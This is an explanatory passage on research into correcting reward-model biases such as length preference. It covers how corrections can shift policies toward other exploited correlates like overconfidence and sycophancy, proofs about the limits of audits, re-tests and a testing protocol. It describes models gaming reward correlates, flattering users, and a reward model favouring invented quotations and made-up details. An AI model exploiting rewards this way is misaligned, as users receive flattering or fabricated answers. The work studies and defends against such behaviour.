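The result depends on the sign of the correlation. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.6, the original reward would raise confidence by 1.1. Removing the weight on length would lower this increase to 0.5 and would also reduce length.

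Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a link between length and sycophancy. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the author of each post to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and between prompts. When the models were asked separately for only a verdict, the verdict had no reliable association with the length of the open-ended answer. These data are observational, and an experiment by Beigi and colleagues points the opposite way. In that experiment, training a policy to exploit a preference for either verbosity or sycophancy also made the other worse. It is therefore hard to predict whether penalising length will increase or reduce sycophancy.

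### Success, substitution and overcorrection

To classify the results of a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same reference policy, one on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. They look at the change in average true reward, $\Delta J$, and the change in the average of each correlate $j$ that the correction did not target, $\Delta_j$.

| True reward | Other correlates stay the same | At least one other correlate changes |
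|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In *reward bias substitution*, a correction aimed at one correlate changes another, and the true reward does not improve. If we treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as a correlate, the strongest length penalty produced harmful substitution.

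*Overcorrection* lowers the true reward without changing another correlate. This can happen because the correction is too strong, or because the targeted feature was partly a constituent. Bu, Huo and colleagues, who proposed adapting the weight on length to the context, report a possible example. Balancing the lengths in the training data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer, and so did using two heads to separate length from quality. Substitution could also have been involved, since nobody measured other correlates in that experiment.

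The definitions depend only on whether the averages changed. They don't require proof that the reward caused the change, and they include a fall in an untargeted correlate as well as a rise. A length correction that also made answers less flattering, without improving them, would count as neutral substitution. That is a surprising name for a harmless side effect, so reports need to give the direction of each change along with the label.

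### What tests on stored answers cannot establish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the original reward, the corrected reward, every feature and the true reward of each stored answer. The result covers accuracy, win rates between stored answers, correlations with length, and any combination of these.

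The idea of the proof is to hold fixed everything the audit examines and change the policy that will later train on the reward. Let an answer have three features, length, confidence and quality, and let

$$r_{\text{true}} = \text{quality}, \qquad r_{\text{learned}} = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{quality}.$$

The correction subtracts length. In the stored answers, length, confidence and quality are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Four reference policies differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their answers. With $\beta = 1$, removing the weight on length changes average confidence and average quality each by the negative of that feature's correlation with length.

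| Result of the correction | Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful correction | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The stored answers and both rewards are the same in all four rows, so every audit score is the same too. The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, where this table uses −0.5. With +0.5, confidence falls instead of rising, which still satisfies the definition. The argument works equally well with −0.5, which fits the length experiment better.

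The proof assumes that training reaches the exact solution of the drift-penalised objective. It also requires features that can vary separately and bounded rewards, so it cuts off the tails of the reference policies' normal distributions. Using normal distributions and linear rewards keeps the calculation short without weakening the conclusion, because one example is enough to prove that audits can't distinguish the outcomes in general.

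The theorem doesn't quantify how often an audit misleads. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance under best-of-N and 0.61 with performance in reinforcement learning. Such a score is useful, but it isn't proof that a particular correction worked.

The argument also assumes that the stored answers come from a different distribution than the reference policy's answers. If the reference policy produced them and the tester knows $\beta$, the tester can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. This works badly when the reference policy rarely gives the answers that training will favour, because the estimate then depends on very few examples.

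Audits that look only at rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the drift penalty. Corrections usually change the spread of scores too. In the illustration with length and confidence, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.81 to 0.5 when the weight on length drops to zero. If the engineers scale the corrected reward back up to its old spread, average confidence rises by 0.8 instead of 0.5, even though the rescaling changes no rankings.

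### What testing the trained policies adds

By the companion theorem, tests can identify the outcome if they also include answers from the policies trained on the original and corrected rewards. The tester measures the average true reward and the average of each correlate under both policies, then looks up the outcome in the table of definitions.

The proof is short because the definitions already refer to these averages. It is useful because it shows that the averages are enough, so the tester doesn't have to recover the full causal structure behind people's preferences. The proof assumes that someone can measure the true reward and has listed the relevant correlates. With a finite sample, no change is exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend ignoring changes smaller than their margin of error.

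The companion theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, because the tester only needs the two policies. The impossibility proof applies there too when the correction acts directly on the reward implied by the policy. Many length corrections change the training loss instead, and Lamparth and colleagues expect the same problem for these but do not give a separate proof.

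### Re-testing two length corrections

They then used best-of-N to test two published corrections for finished reward models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* fits a curve for the score expected at each answer length and subtracts that score from the reward. The probe by Fein and colleagues removes a direction for verbosity from the reward model's activations. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the probe paper and the re-test, so this isn't an independent comparison of the two methods.

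A 1-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K maths problems, and each reward model chose one answer per prompt. Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers, the fitted curve almost eliminated the measured length bias, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

However, best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the correlation within prompts for each reward model. Its last two columns show how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the uncorrected model's on AlpacaEval, after adjusting for length.

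| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve | Correlation, probe | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

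The curve made all four newer reward models prefer shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whether that had been for shorter or longer answers. On the maths problems, however, all five models ended up favouring longer solutions, and the four newer ones depended on length more than before. The RewardBench 2 model's accuracy also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

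The probe improved the choices of four models on AlpacaEval, but again not those of the RewardBench 2 model. That model's correlation between reward and length within prompts fell almost to zero, yet its choices lost more often than they did with the curve. Even a test for this correlation would have missed the failure.

A pooled test can also mislead in the other direction. Fein and colleagues found that the probe raised one reward model's pooled rank correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44. Someone looking only at pooled correlations might have rejected the probe and kept the curve.

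Most of these effects are small. The curve's win rates are all within 2 points of 50%, and a length-controlled win rate can shift when answers get shorter or longer. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution. The re-tests are good evidence that a correction can pass an audit and still fail when a reward model selects answers, but they don't add evidence that confidence replaces length.

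Park and colleagues found a similar gap in direct preference optimisation. The reward implied by a trained policy was only weakly related to length on the original preference data, but much more strongly on the policy's own answers. Adding a length penalty shortened the answers, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in their implied reward in 11 of 12 settings.

### Thirty published corrections

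Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction as they define it.

- Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting. For the fitted curve and the probe, that evidence comes from the re-tests.
- Twelve others tested a trained policy or selected answers and reported an improvement, but did not measure how a stated list of other correlates changed.
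- The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward under optimisation at all.

Not one of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers, although a length correction could easily affect it.

The survey doesn't show that these corrections fail. Success in this strict sense requires a better true reward and no change in any other correlate, but a user may be happy with a method that clearly improves answers while changing their tone a little. The missing measurements matter more when a judge is used in place of the true reward, because if the judge also gives confident answers higher scores, replacing one correlate with another can look like an improvement.

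### How to test a correction

For a developer who wants to claim that a correction worked, the recommended protocol comes down to these steps:

1. Use the original and the corrected reward with the same reference policy, through best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning.
2. Measure the true reward under both, with a judge that does not share the specification of the reward being optimised.
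3. Measure correlates that the correction did not target. For language models, the minimum list is length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Report the standard deviation of the reward scores before and after the correction, since rankings don't reveal a change of scale.
5. Repeat the comparison with at least one more reference policy from a different lineage.
6. Where the correction depends on a set of stored answers, fit it on another set as well, such as answers labelled by people instead of a language model, and see whether the result changes.

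If the true reward falls, the developer should also try weaker versions of the correction. For example, if the full correction subtracts 1 point per standard deviation of length, the developer could train policies with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 points subtracted. If any of these policies earns a higher true reward than the policy trained without the correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something of value, and adjusting its size won't help. The main experiment included a rough version of this test, with penalties of 4 and 8. TriviaQA accuracy was no better with the penalty of 4 than with no penalty.

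The protocol takes a lot of compute. With reinforcement learning, two reference policies and two rewards require four training runs, before any repeats or weaker versions. Best-of-N takes less compute, but it stays closer to the reference policy and may miss behaviors that appear only after long training.

The main experiment covers only part of the protocol. It used one reference policy with 3 billion parameters, one reward model, one set of training prompts and 600 steps, with answers capped at 256 tokens. A larger policy might lose less accuracy under the same penalty, or exploit something other than confidence.

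A test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures, so the list of correlates is another limit. A separate audit of the same Skywork reward model suggests there may be many others. Of 17 suspected features, the reward model favoured 10 that a language-model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details. None of these is on the minimum list. Averages can also hide a change in a listed feature. If a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence may stay the same.

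The protocol also needs a measure of the true reward, which designers lack when they turn to reward learning. TriviaQA has an answer key, but it covers only factual accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not report whether people or an independent judge preferred the shorter answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, so the penalty may have improved those answers for some readers while making the policy worse at trivia. Requests for advice or essays have no answer key, so a developer would need human judges or another model whose errors differ from those of the reward model.
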